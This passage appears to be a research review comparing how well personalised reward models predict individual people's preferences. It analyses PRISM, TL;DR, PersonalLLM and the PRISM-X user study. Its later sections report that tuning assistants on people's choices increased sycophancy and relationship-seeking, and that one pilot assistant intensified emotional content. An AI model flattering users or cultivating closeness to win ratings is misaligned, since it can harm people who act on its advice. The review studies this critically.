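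GPT-4o named the participant's favourite in 40.1% of 1,855 trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants also rated the assistants from 0 to 100, and the assistant they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials. Both answers came from the same sitting, so this figure doesn't reflect changes from one day to the next. The highest achievable accuracy may be lower for a model predicting what someone will prefer next week.

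Yet the simulated rankings closely matched the population's overall preferences. The researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings, separately to the human and simulated rankings. The two sets of estimated strengths for the assistants had a correlation of 0.99, though there were only four assistants.

Both results can hold because a population ranking depends only on how often each assistant wins, not on who prefers it. Suppose 30% of participants like assistant A best, 28% B, 23% C and 19% D. If a simulator ignored the participants and named favourites at random in those proportions, over 1,855 trials it would reproduce the population's shares to within a point or two. But it would match a given participant's favourite only 26% of the time (0.30² + 0.28² + 0.23² + 0.19²).

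Some errors in individual rankings also cancel out in the average. GPT-4o ranked the transcript it read first as the best in 33.8% of trials and the one it read last in only 15.0%. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias favoured no assistant overall, but it made many individual rankings wrong.

Although GPT-4o's simulation matched the population overall, it reversed the top two assistants, ranking one trained on everyone's choices above one that also had a learned embedding for each participant. People had ranked these two so closely that the swap hardly affected the correlation, but it would mislead a developer using the simulation to test whether personalisation works.

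It is unclear how much the profiles contributed to the 40.1%, because GPT-4o had a profile in every condition. It could have beaten chance just by recognising qualities that most people like. For example, the participants and GPT-4o tended to favour longer and more specific responses.

When GPT-4o also had to conduct the conversations, its accuracy fell to 32.3%. It repeated phrases from the profiles and tended towards safe topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also raised abortion and immigration. GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have since trained simulators specifically to imitate people, so newer simulators may do better.

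### Which details matter for a request

A judge given a description of the rater must also decide which parts of it matter. A person's job may affect how they want a tax question answered but not how they want a poem about autumn written. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared human and model decisions about whether a detail about a user should affect a response. They took details that a language model had extracted from real users' conversations and paired them with new prompts.

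Three human annotators each marked about 20% of nearly 4,000 pairings as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. Most of the details that the models marked as relevant were irrelevant according to the majority of the annotators. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a person would agree. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this is not just a weakness of older systems.

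One small model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After training on the human judgments, it reasoned that this detail should not change the answer. The share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%.

The same mistake can affect predictions of preference, because a judge that treats too many details as relevant can nearly always find one that seems to favour either response. It may also reward a response just for mentioning the user. In another part of the study, annotators judged 54.6% of personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. All the LLM judges rated the personalised responses higher than people did. Several open models gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a personal detail, although such mentions made almost no difference to the human ratings.

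These annotators were judging on behalf of other people. They can recognise an obviously irrelevant detail, but in less obvious cases only the user knows whether the detail matters.

### Readable descriptions and invented details

A written description is attractive mainly because the rater can read and correct it. Correcting it gives them control only if the judge's predictions follow the text. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by showing Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings, and asking which belonged together. Gemini matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and at least 90% of the time, after rounding, on the other datasets. The test used the profiles whose predictions differed most, so smaller edits might have less obvious effects. It also doesn't show whether a profile describes the rater accurately.

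Inferred profiles often contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had annotators check details extracted from conversations, and the annotators found problems with 22% more of the details from real conversations than of those from synthetic ones. In just over half of the uncertain cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, it had attributed details of the task to the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own.

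A further check can remove many of these errors. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' decisions and sent the details it flagged back for revision. In a test on 250 details, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%.

Stereotyping is harder to fix, because it can occur even when every fact in the description is true. If the only facts given are that someone is retired and male, the judge has to rely on its associations with retired men. Inferring a profile from a person's own choices avoids this in principle. But several values could explain the same few choices, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. For example, it may describe someone as religious because they prefer cautious answers about abortion, when they just dislike being lectured.

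Even an accurate profile can be intrusive. In the survey of American opinions, the profiles separated conservatives from liberals, although the encoder never saw anyone's political affiliation. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people might prefer to create their own profiles so they can decide what to reveal.

If people can edit their profiles, the edited versions may predict their choices less well. Someone might delete "likes to be agreed with" and still choose flattering answers. The deleted line is useful if the developer only wants to predict the next choice, but the developer should respect the deletion if the profile is meant to let people decide how an assistant treats them.

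## How much accuracy does personalisation add on real choices?

Studies test personalised models on different people, prompts and pairs of responses, so we usually can't tell which method is better by comparing their published accuracies. The most useful studies run several methods on the same choices and include a pooled model. The gain from personalisation is then the personalised model's accuracy minus the pooled model's.

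### Several methods on the same PRISM choices

Lee and colleagues compared VRF, which infers a rater's weights on shared scoring functions, with a pooled model and several other personalised models. They used 623 seen and 623 unseen PRISM raters, and paired the highest- and lowest-rated responses from each interaction. Each method was given about nine of a rater's choices and predicted about nine more. All the methods started from the same small language model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3.

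| Model | Seen raters | Unseen raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no preference training | 54.7% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Pooled reward model | 60.0% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 59.6% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| VRF | 62.1% | 61.6% | 61.8% |

VRF was on average 1.7 points more accurate than the pooled model, or about one extra correct choice in 60. It also beat LoRe and PReF. PAL was 0.7 points better than the pooled model, and VPL was 0.9 points worse.

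The test on unseen raters covers about 5,700 choices. If VRF and the pooled model ordered a fifth of those pairs differently, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy would extend about 1.2 points either way on a single split of the data. Lee and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, which narrows the interval somewhat, but a gain of 1.4 points is still only modest evidence that VRF is more accurate.

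Some of the gain may come from how the model is built and trained rather than from knowing the rater. On PRISM, VRF has 12 scoring functions and a training loss that discounts ambiguous pairs, while the pooled model has one function and the ordinary loss. When Lee and colleagues gave VRF the ordinary loss, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's, so the training method can matter more than information about the rater.

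### Why LoRe's own results look so different

Bose and colleagues ran their own comparison on PRISM, with 643 seen and 643 unseen raters. On average, they had fewer than four choices per rater to learn from.

| Model | Seen raters | Unseen raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not trained on PRISM | 58.8% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 61.4% |
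| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.9% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe improves accuracy by 8.5 points on average, five times as much as VRF. For unseen raters the average gain is 10 points, which is large given that LoRe uses only four choices from each rater.

The two teams probably used different kinds of pairs. Bose and colleagues' raters had about seven conversations each, and half of those conversations supplied just under four choices in total. That suggests one pair per conversation, presumably from the opening turn, where different AI models wrote the responses. Lee and colleagues had about 18 pairs per rater, so most of theirs must come from later turns, where a single AI model wrote both responses. Such pairs are harder to predict. But Bose and colleagues' easier pairs should help a pooled model too, so they don't explain why LoRe's lead is so large.

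The teams also started from different networks. LoRe uses features from a reward model that had already learned from other people's preferences, whereas Lee and colleagues began with a general language model. Network size seems to matter less. When Lee and colleagues replaced VRF's 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one, its accuracy on PRISM rose by only 0.7 points.

A weak pooled model may account for part of LoRe's lead. Bose and colleagues' pooled model fits 4,096 numbers to only about 2,500 choices, so it may have learned many chance patterns. (LoRe fits even more numbers to the same choices, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

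LoRe fits a new rater's weights to that rater's choices alone, without starting from the population average. Its accuracy for unseen raters rose as they supplied more choices, but the first few choices may have helped by identifying scoring functions that suit everybody, rather than by capturing individual tastes. Giving every new rater the average weights of the training raters would show how much of the 71% comes from personalisation.

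LoRe scored below VRF's 61.8% when Lee and colleagues ran it on their own PRISM pairs. The 8.5-point gain needs replication before a developer relies on it.

### More choices from each rater

Each PRISM rater made few choices, so personalisation might help more when people provide hundreds. This can be tested on the TL;DR dataset, in which raters chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The 40 raters whom Bose and colleagues kept made an average of about 4,000 choices each.

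Bose and colleagues trained on 20 of these raters. With 100 choices from each, the pooled model averaged 60.0% and LoRe 65.6%. With 150 from each, the pooled model averaged 63.7% and LoRe 66.5%. The extra 1,000 choices halved LoRe's lead from 5.6 points to 2.8, mainly because the pooled model improved. About 2,000 choices per rater were available for training, so a developer who used them all could probably build a much better pooled model. Lee and colleagues also trained on 150 choices per rater, and VRF beat their pooled model by 2.0 points.

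In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on the five TL;DR raters who had made the most choices. With this much data, all the methods, including the pooled model, were about equally accurate, except for a language model given a few of the rater's past choices in its prompt, which did worst.

A personalised model could add little accuracy for these five raters. At least one of them disagreed with the others on 49% of pairs, but the majority's choice still matched each rater's own choice 81% to 87% of the time, because only one rater dissented in many of those pairs. Some of the remaining 13% to 19% must also come from raters choosing inconsistently.

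### Raters made from reward models

Accuracies are much higher for simulated raters. Bose and Lee both tested these on the *PersonalLLM* benchmark (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), which contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with responses from eight strong AI models. Ten existing reward models scored every response, and each simulated rater's score is a weighted average of those ten scores. This is LoRe's formula, with existing reward models in place of learned scoring functions.

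Zollo and colleagues draw each rater's weights on the ten reward models from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. At α = 0.001, nearly every rater has the same preferences as a single reward model. At higher values, raters combine several models and their preferences become more alike.

The table shows average accuracy over seen and unseen raters at α = 0.001, where tastes differ most. Both teams simulated 1,000 seen raters with 45 choices each and 1,000 unseen raters with nine choices each.

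| Model | Lee and colleagues | Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 93.8% |
| PReF | 87.7% | – |
| VRF | 95.3% | – |

LoRe beat the pooled model by 7.4 points in Bose and colleagues' own paper on the method, but lost to it by 1.4 points in Lee and colleagues' comparison. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network of their pooled model, while Bose and colleagues trained only a linear layer on frozen features. Every personalised method except VRF did worse than the stronger pooled model, including LoRe, whose formula matches the way the raters in Lee and colleagues' comparison were built.

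Accuracies near 90% don't transfer to people for several reasons. First, both teams tested on pairs made up of the response a simulated rater scored highest of the eight and the one it scored lowest. The ten reward models often disagree about which response is best. In Zollo and colleagues' simulations, the most popular response won a majority of votes on only about half of the prompts. But the models seem to agree much more about which is better between a rater's favourite and least favourite, because otherwise the pooled model couldn't have reached 90%.

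Simulated raters are also perfectly consistent. If a model predicts a rater's usual answers with accuracy a, and the rater gives their usual answer with probability p, the accuracy we would observe is

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

This assumes that raters are equally consistent on pairs the model gets right and pairs it gets wrong. Any difference between two models is then multiplied by 2p − 1. With p = 0.80, the figure implied by the small retest study described earlier, VRF's accuracy would fall from 95.3% to about 77% and the pooled model's from 90.4% to about 74%. The gain would fall from 4.9 points to 2.9. This doesn't include the harm that inconsistent choices do in training.

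Finally, reward models average over many people, so a mixture of them may lack an individual's quirks. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated raters closely imitate people. They did find that the simulated population's answers to opinion-poll questions matched the US public's more closely than those of any language model in an earlier study. But a population can have a realistic spread of answers even if none of its members resembles a real person.

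### A separate model for each rater

The simplest form of personalisation is to train a reward model on one person's choices alone. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, including this one, and it was hard to beat.

Their other methods included a pooled model, a model given the rater's ID before the prompt, VPL, and a reward-model version of Li and colleagues' learned rater embeddings. Most of these used Meta's Llama 2 7B. Besides TL;DR, they used two simulated datasets. PersonalLLM uses eight reward models in place of raters. P-SOUPS has raters with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, who disagree on almost every pair.

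Learned embeddings gave the best accuracy on all three datasets. They learn from everyone's choices, which improved accuracy by up to 6% over separate models, the second-best method. This advantage is modest because the separate models had thousands of choices per rater. A separate model would learn very little from only nine choices.

The gains over the pooled model were larger where raters disagreed more. They were largest on P-SOUPS, where the majority's choice matched each rater's own only 51% to 59% of the time, and small on TL;DR. When raters strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36%. A developer comparing methods on P-SOUPS would conclude that the choice matters a great deal, but it made little difference on the human choices in TL;DR.

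An average gain can also obscure which raters benefit. One PersonalLLM rater agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this rater's preferences, separate models captured them, and learned embeddings did so only partly. Suppose a pooled model is 85% accurate for seven raters and 33% accurate for an eighth, for an average of 78.5%. Raising accuracy for the eighth rater to 85% adds 6.5 points to the average, even though accuracy for the other seven stays the same.

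Dong and colleagues also tested how quickly models could adapt to new PersonalLLM raters with 30, 100 or 300 choices. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network on many raters to predict preferences from a few examples, was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on the raters' full data. Using the model of the most similar existing rater was only slightly better than using the pooled model. These raters were again simulated, and even 30 choices is about three times as many as Lee and colleagues' methods had for each PRISM rater.

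### What personal training can damage

A model that fits one person's choices may get worse at judgments that shouldn't depend on the person. Dong and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks good responses above bad ones in chat, reasoning and safety. They began with a reward model that was good at reasoning and safety, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each rater's choices.

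On PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the copies became much better at predicting their raters but lost up to 20% on the safety and reasoning tests. On TL;DR, their scores on both stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can damage a model even without personalisation, and a pooled model fine-tuned on the same choices would help to separate that effect from the effect of personalisation. But TL;DR, which contains only summaries, is the narrowest of the three datasets, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the losses.

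The danger probably depends on how much of the model is personalised. Dong and colleagues measured these losses in models they fine-tuned separately for each rater. A method that personalises only the weight given to lists and headings has far fewer ways to change which answer counts as safe.

### Swapping one rater's model for another's

A personalised model may beat a pooled one because it has more parameters or a better training method. Researchers can measure the effect of individual taste more directly by training identical models on different people's ratings and then swapping the models between people.

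Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, did this with ideas for research projects. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated the ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's ratings for 320 of the requests. They then tested all five reward models on the other 80, using pairs of ideas that a researcher had rated differently.

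| Model trained on the ratings of | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Both human-trained models started from the same network and learned from the same number of ratings of the same ideas, so either could learn what makes a research idea good in general. When the matched model does better, it has most likely learned something specific to its own rater.

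Each model predicted its own rater better than the other model did when the swap was run in both directions. This guards against the explanation that researcher 2 rated more carefully, because the model trained on researcher 2's ratings might then have predicted both people better.

The model matched to each researcher was more accurate than the other researcher's model by 1.9 points for researcher 1 and 5.3 points for researcher 2. The other researcher's model still achieved 93% of the matched model's improvement over chance for researcher 1 and 82% for researcher 2. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both people. The swap in PersonaJudge also lowered accuracy by only a few points.

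Gu and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for the human comparisons. For two of the differences between language-model raters, they resampled the requests 10,000 times and got intervals of about ±3 points. If the human intervals are similar, the difference for researcher 2 is probably real, but the one for researcher 1 could be due to chance. The 80 test requests were also the validation set. If Gu and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training each model, the matched models had a small unfair advantage.

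The swap measures individual taste, but not how much a personalised model improves on one trained on both people's ratings. That pooled model would have twice as much data and might beat either mismatched model. Two people, who each rated 2,000 ideas, are also too few to show how much taste in research varies in general.

The models trained on language models' ratings did much worse for both people, and one scored below chance for researcher 2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those models were given a literature review that the human-trained models didn't get. Even so, a language model's ratings look like a poor substitute for a particular person's.

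Gu and colleagues then used the reward models to train small idea-generating models. Researcher 1 preferred ideas from their own generator to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and researcher 2 did so in 17 of 30. If a researcher had no preference, a result of 19 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten. Even a clear win over GPT-4.1 wouldn't show that the ideas were tailored to the researcher, because they might be better for everyone. Comparing a judge's own generator with one trained for another judge addresses this problem, but only the language-model judges made that comparison. They chose the other judge's generator in 3% to 37% of pairs.

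### How a pooled model learns taste from the prompt

A small gain over a pooled model doesn't always mean that people have similar tastes. The pooled model reads the prompt, which may reveal what kind of person wrote it. If w_u is a rater's weight on a feature, the best a pooled model can do is use the average weight among people who write prompts like x:

E[w_u | x]

Information about the rater helps only with the rest, w_u − E[w_u | x].

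Suppose half of all raters always prefer the response with more jargon and the other half always prefer the plainer one. The first group uses technical terms in 90% of its prompts and the second group in 10%. A pooled model that predicts jargon after a technical prompt and plain language otherwise will be right 90% of the time, so knowing the rater's taste adds only 10 points. If everyone judged the same prompts, the pooled model would be right half the time and knowing the rater's taste would add 50 points.

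PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so pooled models trained on PRISM can pick up taste in this way. This may have happened in Bose and colleagues' study, where the pooled model scored 64.0% on new choices by seen raters and 61.0% on choices by unseen ones, although it received no rater identities. Seen raters' new requests may have resembled their earlier ones. Lee and colleagues' pooled model showed no such difference, so the evidence is mixed.

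A developer whose assistant also reads users' own prompts should compare a personalised model with a pooled model that reads them. To find out how much people's tastes differ, researchers need many people to judge responses to the same prompts, as in the Community Alignment dataset. TL;DR and PersonalLLM also avoid confusing people's tastes with their choice of prompts, because their raters didn't write the prompts.

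### Why accuracies on different pairs can't be compared

The studies of PRISM described so far began with the same participants, but their pooled models differ in accuracy by about eight points.

| Study | Pairs tested | Pooled model | Gain from personal information, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Highest- and lowest-rated responses in each interaction | 60.1% | 1.7 (VRF) |
| Bose and colleagues | About one pair per conversation | 62.5% | 8.5 (LoRe) |
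| Ryan and colleagues | Pairs on which language-model judges disagreed | 63.5% | About 0.5 (personas) |
| Chen and colleagues | Opening-turn responses | 65.8% | 0.13 (earlier requests) |
| Raj | Held-out ratings | 68.3% | 0 (personal offsets and slopes) |

VRF's 61.8% is lower than four of the pooled accuracies in the table, but the studies used different pairs and different networks, so this doesn't show that VRF is a worse model. Chen and colleagues' pooled model was also given the identity of the AI model that wrote each response, which helps a great deal when those AI models range from weak to very good.

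The choice of test pairs can also change the gain. Suppose nearly everyone agrees on 60% of pairs, and a pooled model and a personalised model are both right on 80% of them. On the other 40%, where people are divided, the pooled model is right 50% of the time and the personalised model 60%. Across all pairs, the accuracies are 68% and 72%, a gain of 4 points. A researcher who kept only the divisive pairs would report a gain of 10 points from the same two models. The larger figure is useful for comparing methods, but users would see the smaller one if their everyday choices had the same mix of pairs as the full set.

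Apart from LoRe's result, the gains on PRISM range from nothing to under 2 points. The methods are quite different, and the lack of data per person is a likely reason that all of them gain so little.

### Designing a better test

The pooled model should have the same network, training choices and tuning effort as the personalised one. Lee and colleagues gave their pooled model all the seen raters' choices, including those the personalised methods used to infer taste. They tried many settings for VRF but tuned each of the other methods by its original protocol, so they may have tuned the pooled model less thoroughly.

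To learn how a method will work for new users, researchers also need to test it on raters it wasn't trained on. When they test on raters it was trained on, they should put each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because two choices from one conversation share a topic and a mood. Raj's improvement in predicting ratings shrank when he held out whole conversations. Gu and colleagues similarly kept all five ideas for a request in the same set.

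Accuracy should be calculated for each rater and then averaged, or the raters who made the most choices will dominate the result. The spread across raters matters too, since a method can raise the average while making predictions worse for a minority of them.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling raters, with all of each rater's choices kept together. Repeating the test with different random seeds measures how much training varies, but it doesn't show whether another group of people would give the same result. On TL;DR, each unseen rater contributes over 1,000 test choices, but there are only 20 raters, so a few unusual people could change the result however many choices each made.

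Some raters should also judge the same pairs again a few days later, to measure how consistent their choices are. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the raters' consistency. If a pooled model is right 65% of the time and raters are 75% consistent, a gain of 2 points is a fifth of what was possible. If raters are 67% consistent, the same gain is all that was possible. Dong and colleagues couldn't calculate the gap for the TL;DR raters, the only real people in their study, because they had no consistency figure for them.

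Finally, researchers can run a swap like the one Gu and colleagues ran, giving the personalised model a different rater's history to see how much of its accuracy depends on having the correct rater's history.

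## What happens when personal preference models are put to use?

Developers usually build personalised reward models to make an assistant that each person likes better. Pairwise accuracy measures this only indirectly, because an assistant writes new responses instead of picking between two existing ones. *PRISM-X* tested personalised assistants with the people whose preferences they had learned. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original data collection, 530 PRISM participants returned to compare four assistants without knowing which was which.

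### Four assistants, compared blind

| Assistant | Trained on PRISM choices | Information about the participant | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yes | Learned embedding | 31.8% |
| Pooled | Yes | None | 28.5% |
| Generic | No | None | 22.0% |
| Prompted | No | Written description | 17.7% |

The generic assistant was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The researchers made the pooled assistant by tuning that model on everyone's 2023 choices, without recording who had made them. They trained the personal assistant on the same choices but added an embedding for each participant, using the P-RLHF method described earlier. The prompted assistant had no extra training, but its instructions contained the participant's demographics and, in some cases, a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data.

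Each participant completed four sessions: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each session they wrote a prompt, saw one response from each assistant and picked their favourite. The last column of the table shows these picks. Participants then talked to all four assistants for at least two minutes and ranked and rated the conversations.

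Training on the preferences of a varied group put the pooled assistant 6.5 points ahead of the generic one. Adding each participant's own embedding put the personal assistant another 3.3 points ahead, or about one choice in 30. So about two thirds of the personal assistant's advantage over the generic one came from training that needed no information about the individual.

The comparison between the prompted and generic assistants is harder to interpret because the prompted assistant ran on two sizes of Llama. Half the participants used the larger 70B version and rated it 6.0 points lower out of 100 than the other half rated the 8B version. Across both versions, the prompted assistant scored 3.6 points below the generic one. That implies the 8B version scored only about 0.6 points below the generic assistant, so the written description itself may have made little difference. The researchers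 also note that they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, so a leading model might make better use of a description.

All of these results concern how much people liked a tuned language model. They don't show how often a personal reward model would rank two responses the same way the participant did.

### How clearly did the personal assistant beat the pooled one?

| Measure | Personal compared with pooled | p, corrected for multiple comparisons |
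|---|---|---|
| Favourite first response | Odds 12% higher | 0.054 |
| Ranked first after the conversation | Odds 6% higher | 0.31 |
| Full ranking | Odds 7% higher | 0.075 |
| Preference rating (0–100) | +1.46 | 0.035 |
| How engaging it was (0–100) | +1.77 | 0.018 |
| How likely it was to know their preferences (0–100) | +1.45 | 0.040 |
| Price they would pay per week | +$0.10 | 0.052 |

All seven measures favour the personal assistant, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same people and mostly from the same conversations. The difference between the two assistants was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level on the three 0–100 ratings, but not on the choices, rankings or prices. A finer scale can detect smaller differences, and the difference between these assistants is small. A single participant's ratings typically varied by about 22 points for reasons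 other than the assistant or the topic.

Server failures make the rating gap less convincing. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a response, and the pooled assistant had more of these failures than the others. An error in the first turn lowered a conversation's rating by about 56 points. The 1.46-point gap comes from an analysis that subtracts the average penalty for an error. The gap was 0.9 points when the researchers instead dropped the affected conversations, 0.7 when they dropped every session with an error, and 0.4 when they dropped every affected participant. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so none of these smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero.

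The result for the choice of first response is more robust to this check. After the researchers dropped affected sessions or participants, the personal assistant's odds of being the favourite were still 12% to 13% higher than the pooled assistant's. The evidence therefore suggests that personalisation gives a small advantage, though the advantage could be close to zero.

Even if the personal assistant's advantage is real, it might not come from personalisation. The assistant had extra parameters and a different training loss, so it may be slightly better for everyone. The researchers could test this by giving it another participant's embedding, much as Gu and colleagues swapped reward models between two people. P-RLHF's generic embedding would be another good control.

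The gap might also understate what personalisation can do, because each embedding came from about six conversations held two years earlier. The researchers suggest that the pooled assistant may also have picked up some personal tastes from the prompts, as described earlier.

Participants could not tell which assistants had information about them. In 79.4% of sessions, the first response that felt most personalised was also their favourite. They rated the pooled assistant, which had no information about them, 5.5 points more likely than the generic one to know their preferences. They rated the prompted assistant, which had a description of them in its instructions, 3.9 points less likely than the generic one. Developers who ask users whether an assistant feels personal may therefore only be measuring whether users like it.

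### Longer and more flattering answers

First responses from the two tuned assistants averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic assistant and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing a response by 1.57, so the tuned assistants' extra 49 characters would raise their odds by about 25%. Their odds were actually higher than the generic assistant's by 31% for the pooled assistant and 46% for the personal one. Length could therefore account for most of the pooled assistant's advantage, more than half of the personal assistant's, and nearly all of the prompted assistant's disadvantage.

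The researchers' own adjustment for length gave a similar result. The pooled assistant's lead over the generic one shrank greatly, while the personal assistant kept a significant lead over the generic one on choices, rankings and ratings. The researchers take this as a sign that personalisation does more than lengthen responses, but the remaining lead could come from anything else that tuning changed. Length is unlikely to explain the small gap between the personal and pooled assistants, because their first responses were about equally long.

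The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the assistants' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences). The last column below is the product of the first two figures, a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the tuned assistants' ratings.

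| Trait | Increase with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Rough contribution to rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

People rated the tuned assistants about five points higher than the generic one. Specific answers account for the largest estimated part of that lead, and flattery and friendliness together account for an estimated 1.8 points. The estimates control for length, but they are based on associations, so people may have liked such conversations for other reasons.

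The researchers compared both tuned assistants with both untuned ones, so the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking came from tuning the assistants on people's choices. The comparison doesn't show that the personal embedding made either trait worse. A personalised model could still make them worse for some people, since it would learn to flatter those who reward flattery most.

Other ways of personalising an assistant have also made it more agreeable. In *OP-Bench* (2026), assistants with access to memories of a user wrote in a more deferential and agreeable style than the same assistants without them, whatever the user's background. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, which may have been poor at building the profiles.

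Sycophancy can also build up during a conversation. In *PRISM-X*, a more sycophantic message from a participant predicted a more sycophantic reply in the next turn, and the reverse was also true. The effects were small, at 0.15 points or less for each extra point, and 90% of participants' sycophancy scores were the lowest possible.

### Does satisfying a preference serve the person?

People probably benefit from more specific answers, but flattery can leave them worse off. For example, someone who asks whether they handled an argument badly may enjoy hearing that they didn't, and be harmed by it. A rating given after a few minutes of conversation can't reflect what happens when the person acts on the advice, so a reward model that predicted such ratings perfectly would leave that out too.

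Evidence on longer-term effects is only starting to appear. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant had no personal information, a second group's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third group's received a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire.

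How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. But personalisation did affect how participants sought advice and shared information, and the effects differed between the two methods. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. So far, personalisation seems to affect how people relate to an assistant more than it affects their wellbeing. But five days is a short time, and these assistants received personal information in their instructions instead of learning from people's choices.

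During a pilot, the researchers noticed the assistant intensifying the emotional content of some conversations and changed its instructions for all groups to prevent this. The main trial therefore tested personalisation with a safeguard that a commercial assistant may not have.

A developer can predict what someone will prefer without always supplying it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* makes this point about personal advice, where an assistant can consider how a user sees themselves and still offer criticism. Developers could personalise features such as length and format while keeping accuracy and willingness to disagree the same for everyone. Dong and colleagues found that tuning on individual raters reduced safety, which is another reason to limit what personal choices can change. Developers could also ask people some weeks later whether the advice helped, and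 train on those answers as well.

People's considered wishes are another check on their immediate choices. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants still endorsed their 2023 description of an ideal assistant, even though the share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Agreeing with your own words is easy, so this figure probably overstates how little people had changed. Some participants also edited their descriptions to limit the AI's role, for example by saying it should not act as a therapist or confidant. An assistant tuned to seek a closer relationship would go against such a request even if the same person rated it highly.

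### What people are willing to have a model learn from

At the end of the experiment, participants considered six ways an AI could learn about them. For each, they rated how useful it would be, how much control they would keep and how comfortable they would feel. Each figure below is the mean of the three ratings.

| Source of information | Acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Instructions the person writes | 75.8 |
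| The person's ratings of responses | 72.8 |
| Full chat history | 64.0 |
| Demographics | 60.7 |
| Psychological characteristics | 49.7 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 35.8 |

The researchers call the first two methods active and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Without the camera, the passive average would be about 58. People's main concerns about chat history were control and comfort. They rated it only 5.6 points less useful than written instructions, but about 15 points lower for control and 14 points lower for comfort.

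These participants had volunteered for two studies that involved rating AI responses and sharing personal details, so other people may be more cautious. They had also just spent nearly an hour giving ratings, which may have made that method feel familiar.

A questionnaire can fall on either side of this divide. A question about whether someone likes short answers is close to an instruction, and its purpose is obvious. People also answer a personality scale themselves, but they may not realise that an assistant will use it to infer what they want to hear. The intake questionnaire in Akbulut and colleagues' trial covered demographics, psychological scales, life events and hobbies. The researchers presented it as an eligibility check, let people skip any question, and explained the experiment's purpose afterwards, when participants could ask to have their data permanently deleted. That may suit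 a one-off experiment with an ethics review and a full explanation at the end, but a product that keeps using the answers should explain their use before asking for them.

Demographic data did little to help predict individual choices in most of the studies described earlier, and participants were less willing to share it for personalisation than to write instructions. Developers therefore have a weak case for collecting it to personalise responses. Checking whether an assistant serves some groups badly is a better reason to collect it, but that is a separate use and needs its own explanation and consent.

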